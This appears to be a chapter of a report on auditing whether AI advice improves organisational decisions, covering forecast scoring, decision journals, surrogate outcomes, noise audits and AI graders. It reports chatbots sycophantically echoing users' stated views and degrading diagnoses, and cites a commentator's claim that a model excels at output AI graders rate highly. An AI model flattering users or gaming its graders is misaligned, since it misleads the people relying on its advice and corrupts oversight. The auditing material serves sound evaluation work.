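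To measure accuracy, the auditor can use the Brier score, the squared gap between the probability and the result:

Brier score = (probability − result)²

The score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the result, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, so lower scores are better. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. If the board raises its estimate of reaching the sales target from 60% to 75% and the company reaches it, the score improves from (0.60 − 1)² = 0.16 to (0.75 − 1)² = 0.0625. If the company misses the target, the score worsens from 0.36 to 0.5625. On average, the revision improves the score only if the real chance of success is above 67.5%, the midpoint between the two estimates.

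### How many forecasts it takes

One entry proves nothing about the quality of the advice, because an event with a 75% chance still fails to happen one time in four. The auditor needs enough forecasts to check calibration, meaning whether events that people call 75% likely happen about 75% of the time. Measuring that rate to within ten percentage points takes:

1.96² × 0.75 × 0.25 / 0.10² ≈ 72 forecasts

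An auditor needs more forecasts to show that the advice improved the scores. The table assumes that every forecast moves from 60% to 75%, as the board's did, and that the auditor wants an 80% chance of detecting the improvement.

| What the auditor wants to know | Forecasts needed |
|---|---|
| How often 75% forecasts come true, to within 10 points | About 72 |
| The same, to within 5 points | About 290 |
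| Whether the revision improved the scores, if the real chance is 80% | About 80 |
| The same, if the real chance is 75% | About 260 |

A board can write several forecasts for each decision, but these tend to be right or wrong together. If each decision has ten forecasts with a correlation of 0.2 between their results, the number of forecasts required rises from 260 to about 730, which would take 73 decisions. Few boards make that many large decisions in a decade. A company could pool entries from several departments, provided that they use the same AI system for similar questions. Even for a single decision, the entry is useful as a record of what the directors knew, which outside experts can review without knowing the outcome.

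Forecasts at Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving, show how slowly a record of scored predictions grows. The organisation invites staff who recommend a grant to add forecasts to their written case for it. By March 2022 staff had made 2,850 forecasts, of which 1,345 were ready to score and 743 had been scored. The forecasts were well calibrated but had more room to improve in resolution, the ability to give different probabilities to events that happen and events that don't. For example, someone who gives a 50% chance to every event, when half of them happen, is perfectly calibrated but has no resolution.

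Prieto, who analysed the forecasts for the funder, pooled them into those above and below 50%. The pattern suggested overconfidence, but the evidence was still weak. The scored forecasts may also not have been representative of the rest. At GiveWell, which researches and recommends charities, staff made 660 forecasts about grants between 2021 and 2023, but only 198 had results when the organisation reviewed its record.

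### Evidence that scoring and journals help

The best evidence that ordinary people can improve their probabilities comes from forecasting tournaments. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* describes one that a US intelligence research agency ran from 2011 to 2015. Five teams and a control group forecast hundreds of world events, most of them between a month and a year ahead. Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Developing expert political judgment*, found that less than an hour of training improved Brier scores by 6% to 11% over four years. (The tournament used the original form of the score, which runs from 0 to 2, so its figures are twice as large as those here for the same yes-or-no forecast.)

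An 11% improvement would lower a score of 0.16 to about 0.14, which is useful but modest. The forecasters also answered many questions and learned the results fairly soon, which directors rarely do. *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) examined work closer to a board's. It scored over 1,500 forecasts from about six years of real intelligence reports and found them well calibrated. Professionals can therefore give well-calibrated probabilities for important and uncertain events, at least when forecasting is their job.

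There is little direct evidence on whether keeping a decision journal improves an organisation's decisions, and there seems to be no published trial. The usual argument for journals is that people later recall their reasoning in a way that flatters them. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman argues this in Alliance for Decision Education's *Keeping a Decision Journal*, and the website Farnam Street makes much the same argument. It is plausible, but it supports journals as a record more than as a way to make better decisions.

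*Decision Advisor* (Sadurska, Greenberg and Castle, 2024) is the nearest thing to a direct test. It randomly assigned people facing a personal decision to two groups. One used a program that prompted them to think of more options, consider their biases and estimate the value of each option. The control group only wrote down the decision, the number of options and the one they thought best. The program made its users more confident at the time, but up to six months later they were slightly less satisfied than the control group, significantly more regretful and more likely to say they had postponed the decision for too long.

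This is weak evidence against journals. Only 194 of the 381 people who reached a decision answered the later survey, and regret is a poor measure of decision quality. The control group also kept a brief record, so the trial tested extra analysis rather than record-keeping. The trial suggests that a long form could do harm by delaying decisions, and that an entry should take minutes rather than days.

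### What happens when people commit first

Recording a judgment before the advice might itself affect how people use the advice. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, tested this with 19 veterinary radiologists, who looked for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw the AI's results along with the image. The other eight made a diagnosis before seeing the results and could then revise it.

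| | AI results shown at once | Own diagnosis first |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the AI | 91% | 89% |
| Accuracy on all findings | 91% | 90% |
| Accuracy on clearer findings when the AI was right | 96% | 94% |
| Accuracy on clearer findings when the AI was wrong | 62% | 66% |
| Images on which they found the AI useful | 36% | 17% |

Radiologists who recorded their judgment before seeing the AI's advice changed only 70 of their 10,560 judgments. They seem to have followed wrong advice less often, but also right advice less often, so the two effects roughly cancelled out. The AI alone was right 94% of the time, so they could have gained by following its advice more often. Committing first did not make them slower on average. With so few participants, the differences in accuracy could be due to chance, but the radiologists were clearly reluctant to revise their judgments.

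Doctors in a later trial were much more willing to change their minds. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues gave 70 US physicians written cases and a version of GPT-4 that compared its own analysis with theirs. Physicians who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85% on average. Those who answered first scored 75% before seeing it and 82% afterwards. The difference between 85% and 82% could be due to chance, though the AI-first group did significantly better on the final diagnosis and next steps. Among those who answered first, scores on these two parts rose in 36% of cases and fell in 8% after they saw the AI's analysis.

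An auditor could compute the same figures from a journal, but some of the improvement may come from people spotting their own mistakes when they look at a case again, rather than from the advice. For a fair comparison, the auditor would ask some of them to reconsider without advice, or with advice from a different source.

In the Nvidia experiment described earlier, every manager made a private forecast before getting advice (Çelebi, 2025, *AI made executives worse at stock picking*). Parra-Moyano and colleagues report that forecasts became less accurate after managers used ChatGPT and more accurate after they talked to colleagues. Both groups could revise their forecasts, so the chance to revise can't by itself explain the difference.

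### A chatbot that returns the user's own view

The first judgment is most useful as a check if the AI has not seen it. Everett and colleagues instructed their system to analyse each case independently before considering the physician's answers. Yet in a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list included all three of the physician's diagnoses 3% of the time when it had not seen those diagnoses and 48% of the time when it had. A physician who reads such a list may take it for a second opinion, even though much of it repeats their own diagnoses.

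This is a form of sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to agree with the user or flatter them. Suppose that the board in the example had typed that it was leaning towards entering the market. An auditor who has the log can put the same question to the same model in new conversations and change only the stated view:

| What the chatbot reads about the board's view | Its estimate of the chance of success |
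|---|---|
| Nothing | 64% |
| The board leans towards entering | 80% |
| The board leans against entering | 50% |

In this case, 16 of the 80 points came from the board's own opinion. If the board had received the estimate of 64% and still moved three-quarters of the way towards it, its final estimate would have been 63% instead of 75%. The AI's answers vary from one conversation to the next, so the auditor should repeat each version perhaps 20 times and compare the averages.

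Where several people asked the chatbot about the same decision separately, the auditor can also check whether its advice varied with their initial views. If directors whose initial estimates were 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% received estimates of 36%, 52%, 68% and 84%, each got an answer close to their own. They may have given the chatbot different facts, however, so the auditor should read the conversations before attributing the pattern to the chatbot.

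Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, ran this kind of test on 61 published medical cases with 21 versions of eight models. They asked the models for a diagnosis without a clinician's view, then with a good or misleading one. A misleading view lowered the share of answers that included the correct diagnosis by an average of 5.4 percentage points. The loss was 29.8 points for GPT-4o and close to zero for Gemini 3 Pro. A good view raised the share by 20.4 points, but the clinician's list already contained the correct diagnosis, so some of that gain came from models repeating it.

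Newer models have since replaced most of these, so an organisation should test the one it uses. Lopez and colleagues also found that telling the AI the clinician was uncertain recovered the accuracy lost to a misleading view, in the three models they tried this on. The simplest protection is still to ask for the AI's view first and keep the person's judgment where the AI can't read it.

Sycophantic advice does not always make decisions worse. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,500 Americans ten tasks each from a set of 30, such as dividing money between savings and shares or estimating a tax bill. Participants first said which way they were leaning. Some then decided alone, and others talked to a chatbot for about three minutes. The chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the person's leaning. If people had simply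 accepted the arguments they heard, those who leaned in opposite directions would have ended further apart.

Instead they ended 0.22 standard deviations closer together than people who had no chat. The chatbot also slightly improved accuracy on tasks with a correct answer. When Conlon and Schwardmann told it to be more supportive, the two sides converged less, but still did not move further apart than people without a chatbot. Of 249 researchers who predicted the result, 82% expected the gap to widen. The most likely explanation is that people learned something from the chatbot's facts and counterarguments and partly discounted its flattery.

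Other experiments are more worrying. Conlon and Schwardmann cite *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) as evidence that AI can make people more inclined to look for support for what they already believe. They also discuss *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), in which people were less willing to repair a personal conflict after talking to a sycophantic AI than to one that challenged them. That comparison doesn't show whether they would have done better without AI. Directors who have already argued for an acquisition may be more like people in a quarrel than people estimating a tax bill, so a company should not assume that its board would discount the flattery.

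An auditor therefore needs to check both the advice and its effect. A chatbot can slant its arguments towards the user and still improve the decision. A high weight of advice can also mislead, because someone who moves from 60% to 62% on advice of 62% has a weight of 1 but has hardly changed their mind.

### Objections to keeping a journal

Keeping a journal changes the decisions recorded in it. The radiologists who recorded a judgment before seeing the AI's advice used the AI less, so their record would understate its influence on colleagues who saw the advice immediately. For frequent decisions, an organisation can measure this effect by requiring a first judgment on a random half of cases. For rare decisions, it can make the journal a permanent part of its process. The audit then describes the process the organisation uses, but not how the advice would work without a journal.

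People may also change what they record because they know it will be audited. A manager who wants an acquisition approved has a reason to put its chance of success at 90% instead of 60%, while one who fears blame may hedge. Intelligence analysts may hedge too. They were more underconfident on forecasts that mattered more to policy, and *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market* (2019) suggests that pressure to account for their judgments could be the reason.

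The Brier score gives some protection against this, because people get their best expected score by writing what they believe. Someone who believes 60% expects a score of 0.24 by writing 60% and a worse score of 0.28 by writing 80%. But the difference will hardly matter to a manager who cares more about the deal than the score. Someone with no stake in the decision should choose some of the questions and score all of them. As with prepared cases, the scores should not affect anyone's pay.

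People who know that advice is coming may make a careless first judgment. In the X-ray experiment, about three-quarters of the probability entries were 0%, the pre-filled value. Many were probably sincere, since most findings were absent, but Fogliato and colleagues could not tell these from entries the radiologists had left untouched. Careless first judgments make the advice look more useful than it is, because almost any later answer will be an improvement. The form should start blank and ask for a reason. The organisation can also tell staff that chance will decide whether they receive advice, so their first judgment may be final. For a one-off decision, a board could withhold the advice from one or two directors until they have given a final view.

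The hardest objection to answer is that, in the United States, the other side in a lawsuit can usually demand relevant internal documents, including journal entries, in a process known as discovery. A director who thinks a product has a 20% chance of failing a safety test may expect that estimate to appear in court, and so write something blander or nothing at all. A company should take legal advice before it starts a journal, set one rule for how long to keep entries, and stop deleting them as soon as it expects a lawsuit. Entries that stick to options, probabilities and facts will cause less embarrassment than remarks about colleagues. Directors will still be somewhat less candid. But the company's conversations with the chatbot may be open to the same demand, and without a journal they could be the only surviving record of how the board decided.

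## When the outcome comes late or never

A decision journal preserves what the directors expected, but an auditor still needs something to score their decision against. Four different problems can stand in the way, and each calls for its own methods:

| Problem with the outcome | Example | What an auditor can use |
|---|---|---|
| It arrives late | Default within two years | A prediction from early measurements, checked later |
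| It appears for only some cases | Repayment by refused applicants | Random holdouts and ranges |
| The record measures something else | Health spending in place of illness | A better measurement on a sample of cases |
| Experts disagree about the right answer | The premium for an unusual factory | Noise audits and blind re-review |

One decision can have several of these problems. The lender waits two years for defaults, never sees them for the applicants it refused, and may care more about lost principal than about missed payments. Earlier sections covered the problem of outcomes that appear for only some cases. A random holdout cancels it out, contraction works around it, and a lender can also approve a few applicants it would normally refuse. The other three problems need different tools.

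### Predicting late outcomes from early ones

A surrogate outcome is an early measurement that stands in for an outcome that arrives late, as when cancer researchers use tumour size in place of mortality. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2019), in *The Surrogate Index*, proposed combining several early measurements into one prediction. The lender could apply the method to its holdout in three steps:

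1. Using old loans, estimate the chance of default within two years from what the lender knew after three months, such as arrears and account balances.
2. Use that estimate to give every loan in the trial a predicted chance of default. This prediction is the surrogate index.
3. Subtract the average index in the unadvised arm from the average in the advised arm.

The result estimates the effect of the advice on two-year default, 21 months early. If the advice also changes who gets a loan, the lender can put the predicted chance of default, *p*, into the score it used for the holdout. That score measures loss, so lower is better. A default scores 1, a repaid loan scores −*w*, where *w* is the loss weight, and a refusal scores 0. The expected score for an approved loan is therefore *p* − *w*(1 − *p*).

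Athey and colleagues tried the method on a Californian job training experiment with nine years of results. Employment in the first six quarters would have been enough to estimate the programme's long-term effect on average employment, with standard errors 35% smaller than those from waiting for the long-term results. The errors are smaller because the index leaves out variation in the late outcome that the early measurements can't predict.

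*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) lists the three assumptions behind the method. In the lender's case they are:

- The draw that decided which officers or cases got the advice was random, or as good as random given the facts on file.
- The advice affects default only through the early measurements. Two similar borrowers with the same three-month record must be equally likely to default, whether or not the officer saw the advice.
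- A given three-month record means the same thing in the trial as it did in the old loans.

A holdout satisfies the first assumption. The second assumption is the hardest to defend, and it can fail badly when the advice changes the terms of a loan.

### How three-month arrears can mislead

Suppose the tool also recommends loan terms and often suggests that borrowers pay only interest for the first six months. Officers make 1,000 loans to similar borrowers in each arm. Among the lender's old loans, 60% of borrowers who were in arrears at three months defaulted within two years, compared with 5% of those who had paid on time.

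| Per 1,000 loans | Unadvised | Advised | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| In arrears at three months | 100 | 60 | −40 |
| Defaults that the index predicts | 105 | 83 | −22 |
| Actual defaults after two years | 105 | 130 | +25 |

For the advised arm, the index predicts 60 × 0.60 + 940 × 0.05 = 83 defaults. But small early payments kept some borrowers out of arrears even though they couldn't afford the full instalments that followed. Of the 940 who had paid on time, 10% defaulted instead of the predicted 5%, which brought the total to 130. The late outcome got worse even though the early measurement improved, which statisticians call the surrogate paradox.

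The lender could add the size of the coming instalments to the index, but this works only if some of its old loans had similar terms and went to similar borrowers. If officers used to offer interest-only periods to their strongest customers, the old records would make such periods look safe.

The index can also mislead when the tool affects the late outcome only through the early ones. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) explains that a hidden cause of both the early and late outcomes will make the estimated effect too large. For example, borrowers with savings rarely fall into arrears and rarely default. If the tool prompts officers to send payment reminders, arrears will fall, but borrowers' savings won't change. An index trained on old loans would therefore overstate how many defaults the reminders prevent.

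### How often early results reverse

The broadest evidence comes from online platforms, which run thousands of short experiments a year and want to know their long-term effects. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop where 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities agreed that short-term results rarely reverse in the long term. In 200 tests at Netflix, a launch decision made after two weeks would have matched one made after two months 95% of the time.

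The experts expected reversals mainly from changes to content quality, aggressive efforts to raise revenue, and pricing. When Facebook stopped penalising clickbait and similar content for a random group of users, those users were more active after one month but less active after two years. Loan terms are a form of pricing, so the Netflix figure is less reassuring for a lender whose tool affects them. Two months is also short compared with the life of a loan.

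The experts also found that an early version of the late outcome, such as activity this week for activity in six months, is often hard to improve on. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) found a larger benefit from combining measurements. After the first month, its index gave estimates indistinguishable from those based on actual revenue over 18 months. Choosing whom to target using only revenue from the first one to six months was not detectably better than existing practice. The two findings are compatible because the workshop mostly judged an early measurement by whether it led to the same launch decision as the late outcome, which is an easier test than working out which customers to treat differently.

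Sigerson and colleagues warn that confidence intervals from an index are often too narrow, because they leave out the chance that the index's assumptions are wrong. The 35% gain in precision in the job training study therefore holds only if the assumptions are right. They also warn that staff may learn to change the early measurement directly. One participant described a platform that finds a link between engagement at seven days and at 60 days, and then sends notifications every seven days. A lender's officers could similarly phone every borrower just before the three-month check.

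An organisation can't validate an index without following at least some cases to the end. The lender should keep tracking its first few thousand trial loans for the full two years, even if it has to decide about the tool sooner. After one year, it can partly check the index by comparing the difference it predicted between the arms with the difference in defaults so far. In the example, this would probably have revealed the problem, because full instalments began in month seven.

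### When the record measures something else

Waiting for an outcome doesn't help if the organisation records the wrong one. A well-known case is a commercial algorithm that US hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) found that the algorithm predicted patients' future costs as a proxy for how ill they were. Because Black patients had less access to care, the health system spent less on them than on equally ill white patients, so Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same risk score. Removing the disparity would have raised the share of Black patients among those receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

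An audit that scored decisions by cost would have missed this, and could have blamed the staff who got it right. Suppose a nurse has two places on a care programme and four candidates:

| Patient | Serious conditions | Cost next year |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | $9,000 |
| B | 3 | $7,000 |
| C, who lives far from a clinic | 5 | $6,000 |
| D | 2 | $4,000 |

Without advice, the nurse chooses A and C, who have ten serious conditions between them and a combined cost of $15,000. The tool recommends A and B, who have eight conditions and a combined cost of $16,000, and the nurse follows the recommendation. The advice has therefore improved the choice as measured by cost but made it worse as measured by illness.

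*Ground(less) Truth*, by Guerdan, Coston and colleagues, explains why audits that score decisions against a proxy outcome tend to favour the AI tool. The model learns to predict the proxy, while a person usually considers the broader outcome it stands for, such as illness or future job performance. Scoring both by the proxy therefore judges the person on something they weren't trying to predict. The paper identifies five sources of error in proxy labels and finds that only a small fraction of past experiments on people and AI had examined them.

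Some tests use a proxy that their designers know is weak because they have nothing better. *TastyBench*, for example, tests whether AI models can recognise good research by asking them which papers will gather citations fastest, but it says this proxy is probably flawed.

An auditor can test a proxy by measuring the outcome it stands for on a random sample. Obermeyer and colleagues compared the health of Black and white patients with the same risk score. If the proxy is a manager's performance ratings, the auditor could similarly have independent assessors watch 200 employees at work and check whether men and women with equal ratings perform equally well. If they don't, advice that improves ratings may only reproduce the manager's preferences. The auditor can also score the decisions by several proxies with different weaknesses. Agreement between them is some reassurance, but they may agree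 because they share a flaw.

### Measuring noise without knowing the answer

For some decisions, experts can't agree on the right answer even in hindsight. An insurer that prices cover for one factory will never learn the correct premium, because whether the factory burns down doesn't show how likely a fire was. A noise audit gives several people the same case and measures how far their answers differ. It doesn't require a correct answer, so it is one of the few tests available for such decisions.

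Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein popularised the method in their book *Noise* (2021). In 2015, Kahneman gave a series of cases to 48 underwriters at a large insurer, according to Insurance Thought Leadership's *Our big problem noise*. The audit divided the difference between two people's figures by the average of those figures. For example, premiums of $8,000 and $14,000 differ by $6,000 and average $11,000, which gives a difference of about 55%.

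strategy+business' *How noisy is your company* reports that this was also the median difference the audit found between underwriters. Between claims adjusters, who decide how much to pay out, it was 43%. When the three authors asked 828 executives in various industries how much variation they expected in expert judgments, the median answer was 10%.

Two underwriters can set very different prices and still both tell good risks from bad. One might charge 55% more than the other on every case while both rank the cases in the same order. The figures therefore don't support Kahneman's conclusion, in an interview quoted in Conversable Economist's *Bias has been overestimated at the expense of noise* (2019), that the underwriters were "absolutely wasting their time" in assessing risk. An auditor should report separately how much people differ in their general severity and how much they differ over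 particular cases.

The lender could give 20 old files to all its officers, showing the advice on each file to a random half of them. For approvals and refusals, the natural measure is the chance that two officers chosen at random disagree. If a share *q* of officers approve a file, that chance is 2*q*(1 − *q*), so two officers have a 37.5% chance of disagreeing on a file that 75% of them approve.

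### Why less noise can mean more error

Advice usually makes people's answers more alike, since everyone sees the same recommendation. Whether it makes them better depends on what the recommendation is. For numerical judgments on one case, the average squared error has two parts:

average squared error = bias² + noise²

Bias here is the gap between the average judgment and the right answer, and noise is the standard deviation of the judgments. Suppose four underwriters each set a premium for insuring the same factory, first without advice and then with a tool that suggests $13,000. The right premium is $10,000, but nobody knows this.

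| In thousands of dollars | Without advice | With advice |
|---|---|---|
| Premiums | 7, 9, 11, 13 | 12, 13, 13, 14 |
| Average premium | 10 | 13 |
| Noise² | 5.0 | 0.5 |
| Bias² | 0 | 9.0 |
| **Average squared error** | **5.0** | **9.5** |

A noise audit would show that the advice had removed 90% of the noise², even though the error has almost doubled. The insurer has also lost a way of catching mistakes, because averaging the four advised premiums repeats the tool's error, while the average of the four independent premiums would have been exactly right.

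The audit can still yield a firm conclusion in one case. If the advice leaves the average judgment on each file where it was, bias can't have changed, so any reduction in noise is a gain whatever the right answer may be. When the average does move, the auditor can calculate how high or low the right answer would have to be for the advice to help. If *t* is the right premium in thousands of dollars, the change in the example is:

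change in squared error = (0.5 − 5.0) + (13 − *t*)² − (10 − *t*)² = 64.5 − 6*t*

This is negative when *t* is above 10.75, so the advice helps if the right premium is more than $10,750 and does harm if it is less. Experts who would never agree on an exact premium might well agree on whether it is above or below $10,750.

### Blind re-review by experts

Re-review asks experts to decide old cases again. It takes more work than a noise audit, but can give the auditor an answer to score decisions against:

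1. Draw a random sample of advised and unadvised decisions.
2. Remove the tool's output, the original decision and its reasons, the officer's name, and anything that happened afterwards.
3. Have at least two experts decide each case separately and say how confident they are.
4. Compare their answers with the original decisions in each arm.

The blinding prevents outcome bias and stops reviewers from deferring to the tool or to a colleague. A board's journal entry can go through the same process.

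Experts may not agree enough for their answers to be useful. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked ten AI safety researchers to score 135 research proposals, with four researchers scoring each, and then to discuss their disagreements in pairs. Before the discussions, researchers from different pairs agreed on which of two proposals was better 53% of the time, close to chance. Afterwards, agreement rose to 68% on the comparisons about which they felt strongly confident, but it was 49% over all comparisons, so discussion did not help in general. Some of the original disagreements came from misreading.

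For this reason, an auditor should collect confidence ratings and report how many cases the experts left unresolved. Dropping those cases produces cleaner scores but limits the audit to the clearer decisions. If advice helps or harms mostly in close calls, the result could be badly unrepresentative.

### A review that measured the wrong thing

Re-review can also fail because of what the reviewers count as an error. The US Board of Veterans' Appeals decides disputes over disability benefits. For almost 15 years, it sent a random 5% to 10% of its judges' draft decisions to a team of full-time attorneys, who wrote to the judge if they found a legal error. In *Quality review of mass adjudication*, Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues (2019) used the random selection to test whether the review worked. Across nearly 600,000 cases, the review had no appreciable effect on how often veterans appealed or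 won a reversal.

The Board nevertheless told Congress that its decisions were 91% to 95% accurate. *New research finds flaws in veterans' claims system*, a summary from Stanford University's economic policy institute (SIEPR), describes the reviewers' definition of error as extremely deferential. When veterans appealed decisions that the reviewers had passed as error-free, almost three-quarters of the cases came back to the Board.

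That figure doesn't mean that three-quarters of the Board's decisions were wrong, because veterans appeal the decisions they think they can overturn, and a court may return a case for an inadequate explanation even if the result was right. The comparison between reviewed and unreviewed cases is stronger evidence, because the decisions the attorneys reviewed were chosen at random. Ho and colleagues argue from internal records that the failure was probably by design. The Board was judged by its own accuracy rate, and finding more errors would have lowered it. David Ames, a co-author who once headed the review office, called the rate "an essentially arbitrary number".

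Later government audits found much the same weakness. Curda (2023), in *VA Disability Benefits*, told Congress on behalf of the Government Accountability Office (GAO) that reviewers counted only errors the Board considered "undebatable", and that judges could decline to correct them. The Board reviewed about 300 cases a month, enough to estimate its yearly accuracy rate to within about 1.5 percentage points, but that rate counted only undebatable errors. Meanwhile, the court was returning about 80% of the decisions veterans appealed.

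The Board also didn't check whether its judges decided similar cases alike, and rejected GAO's recommendation to study this. GAO had found 21 years earlier, in *Veterans' Benefits* (2002), that the department did not assess consistency among the people deciding claims. A noise audit would have measured that consistency without anyone needing to define an error.

If reviewers of AI-advised decisions ask only whether each decision was defensible, almost every decision will pass, with or without the advice, so the review won't show whether the advice helped. Reviewers should record what they would have decided, and should not report to whoever bought the AI tool. Re-reviewing a random sample also lets the organisation test, as Ho and colleagues did, whether the review itself improves anything.

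### AI models as graders

Experts are expensive, so organisations may want to use an AI model for the re-review. A model can read 10,000 files in a day, and the auditor can easily hide the outcome from it. But it can replace the experts only if its judgments would match theirs.

Baig and colleagues tested this on the 92 pairs of proposals in which a researcher was strongly confident and scored one proposal at least two points higher than the other on a five-point scale. Other researchers would have agreed with that preference an estimated 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, and the rest did no better than chance could explain. These included Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, two of the leading models on general tests of AI agents.

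With 92 pairs, each score has a margin of error of about ten points either way, so the ranking of the models means little. A reader commenting on *TASTE* objected that both people and models had too few resources, and estimated that the researchers had about ten minutes per proposal. Nobody carried out the proposed research, so the test measures agreement with experts and can't show who was right. Even so, the result is poor for models that lead on other tests.

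Models do much better when an experiment can settle the question. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) tested models on eight open-ended AI research tasks, in which they designed a series of experiments and drew conclusions from the results. Claude Opus 5.5 needed less than half as much computing power as the best human expert to reach the same score. Designing experiments is a different task from judging proposals, so comparing the two tests doesn't show what causes the gap. But the results suggest that a model's general ability is a poor guide to how well it will grade decisions that nobody can check.

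Baig and colleagues also found two faults that an auditor can test for. Swapping the order of two proposals changed models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much credit to proposals that answered the question in the prompt, despite instructions not to. Removing the question improved their accuracy by 17 points on the pairs where this mattered, though there were only 18. An auditor should show the grader every pair in both orders and leave out anything it doesn't need.

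Narrow questions may also be safer than general ones. In *ProfBench* (Wang, Jung and colleagues, 2025), experts made more than 7,000 checks of professional reports against specific criteria. A lender could likewise ask a model whether the officer noticed that the accounts contradict the tax return, rather than whether the decision was good. Experts still have to choose the criteria, and a decision can meet all of them and be wrong.

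A grader may also favour advice from models like itself, as may have happened in the first Penda Health study. *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives a commentator's impression that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly. If so, an organisation that takes advice from one model and has another grade the results could see its scores rise without its decisions improving.

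### Correcting machine scores with an expert sample

An imperfect grader can still be useful if experts check a random sample of its work. The auditor measures the grader's average error on the sample and subtracts it from the grader's average over all the cases:

corrected score = machine average on all cases + (expert average on the sample − machine average on the sample)

Statisticians call this prediction-powered inference. Suppose a model grades 5,000 advised and 5,000 unadvised decisions as sound or unsound, and experts re-review 400 of each without seeing its grades:

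| Share of decisions rated sound | Advised | Unadvised |
|---|---|---|
| By the machine, all 5,000 | 86% | 80% |
| By the machine, sample of 400 | 85% | 80% |
| By experts, same sample | 76% | 78% |
| Correction | −9 points | −2 points |
| **Corrected score** | **77%** | **78%** |

The machine's grades alone show a gain of six percentage points. After the correction, the advised decisions are one point worse, which is well within sampling error. The auditor has to calculate a separate correction for each arm, because a single correction would lower both scores equally and leave the false gain in place.

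The method saves only a modest amount of expert time. If the machine and the experts disagree on 15% of the advised sample and 10% of the unadvised one, the corrected difference has a standard error of about 2.5 points, compared with 3.0 from the 800 expert reviews alone. Ten thousand machine grades therefore add about as much precision as 330 more expert reviews. If the machine agreed with experts only 60% of the time, the correction would be so noisy that the auditor would get a more precise estimate from the expert reviews alone.

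The correction also aligns the machine's scores with the experts' judgments, so if the experts share a mistaken belief about which borrowers are reliable, the corrected scores will reflect it too.

### Reporting what nobody can test

Some claims about advice can't be tested until late outcomes arrive, and others can never be tested. For the first two years, the lender can't confirm that its advice affects default only through the early measurements. No one will ever learn what would have happened to a particular company if its board had stayed out of the market. When there is no outcome to check against, no one can show that a panel of experts was right, even if the panel was unanimous.

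An auditor can often replace an untestable assumption with a threshold. In the interest-only example, the index predicted 22 fewer defaults per 1,000 loans. Suppose the new terms add *d* percentage points to the default rate of the 940 borrowers who had paid on time at three months. The change in defaults is then:

change in defaults per 1,000 loans = −22 + 9.4 × *d*

This is zero when *d* is about 2.3. The auditor can report that the advice reduces defaults unless the terms add more than 2.3 points to those borrowers' default rate. A credit manager who knows how much instalments rise in month seven may well doubt that the terms add so little. In the example, the terms added five points.

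Bounds do the same for outcomes that are missing altogether. Suppose an employer gave managers a hiring tool at random and wants to know how many of the people they hired did well:

| Per 100 hires | Advised | Unadvised |
|---|---|---|
| Did well | 60 | 55 |
| Did badly | 20 | 35 |
| No usable record | 20 | 10 |
| **Possible share who did well** | **60% to 80%** | **55% to 65%** |

The advice could have made hiring anywhere from 5 points worse (60% against 65%) to 25 points better (80% against 55%). This range requires no assumption about the missing records. If the auditor assumes that people without a record did equally well in both groups, the range narrows to a gain of 5 to 15 points. Reporting both ranges shows readers that the favourable conclusion depends on that assumption. A manager who knows that the advised hires without records mostly left after a quarrel has good reason to reject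 the assumption.

Bounds don't help with the board's single decision, because the option not taken could have turned out in almost any way. The auditor can still report that six of nine outside experts who read the journal entry blind would have entered the market, which is evidence about whether the choice was reasonable given what the directors knew. To assess the advice, the auditor would also have to ask nine other experts to decide with the AI's analysis, and even then could report only that the analysis had changed what experts chose.

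## What bank model validation offers and omits

In decades of using credit scores, banks have met most of the problems described so far, including outcomes that take years, rejected applicants whose repayment can't be observed, and staff who overrule the score. They respond with model risk management, which means documenting, validating, monitoring and challenging their quantitative models. It is the most developed practice of its kind, and an auditor in a hospital or a personnel department could borrow a lot from it. But its tests mostly measure the model, and a bank can pass all of them without learning whether the model's advice improves decisions.

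### How the guidance developed

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the United States, issued *Credit Scoring Models* in 1997. This guidance made managers responsible for understanding their models, using them only for their intended purpose and validating them regularly.

In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the OCC published much broader guidance (SR 11-7). American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion article, traces it to the 2008 financial crisis. Before the crisis, banks relied on complex models that underestimated how closely losses would move together under stress, and too few people challenged the models. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) adopted the guidance in 2017. On April 17, 2026 all three regulators replaced it with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance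 on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2. The OCC issued the same text as Bulletin 2026-13 and, according to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), withdrew its 1997 guidance on credit scoring at the same time.

The Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011) identified errors in a model and misuse of a sound model as the two main sources of model risk. Regulators have therefore recognised for 15 years that good models can lead to bad decisions, but they developed detailed tests for model errors and far fewer for misuse.

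### Validating the lender's tool

Suppose the invented lender is a bank and its tool is a conventional statistical model that estimates each applicant's chance of defaulting within two years. The validator should be someone who did not build the model, does not use it, and has no stake in the result.

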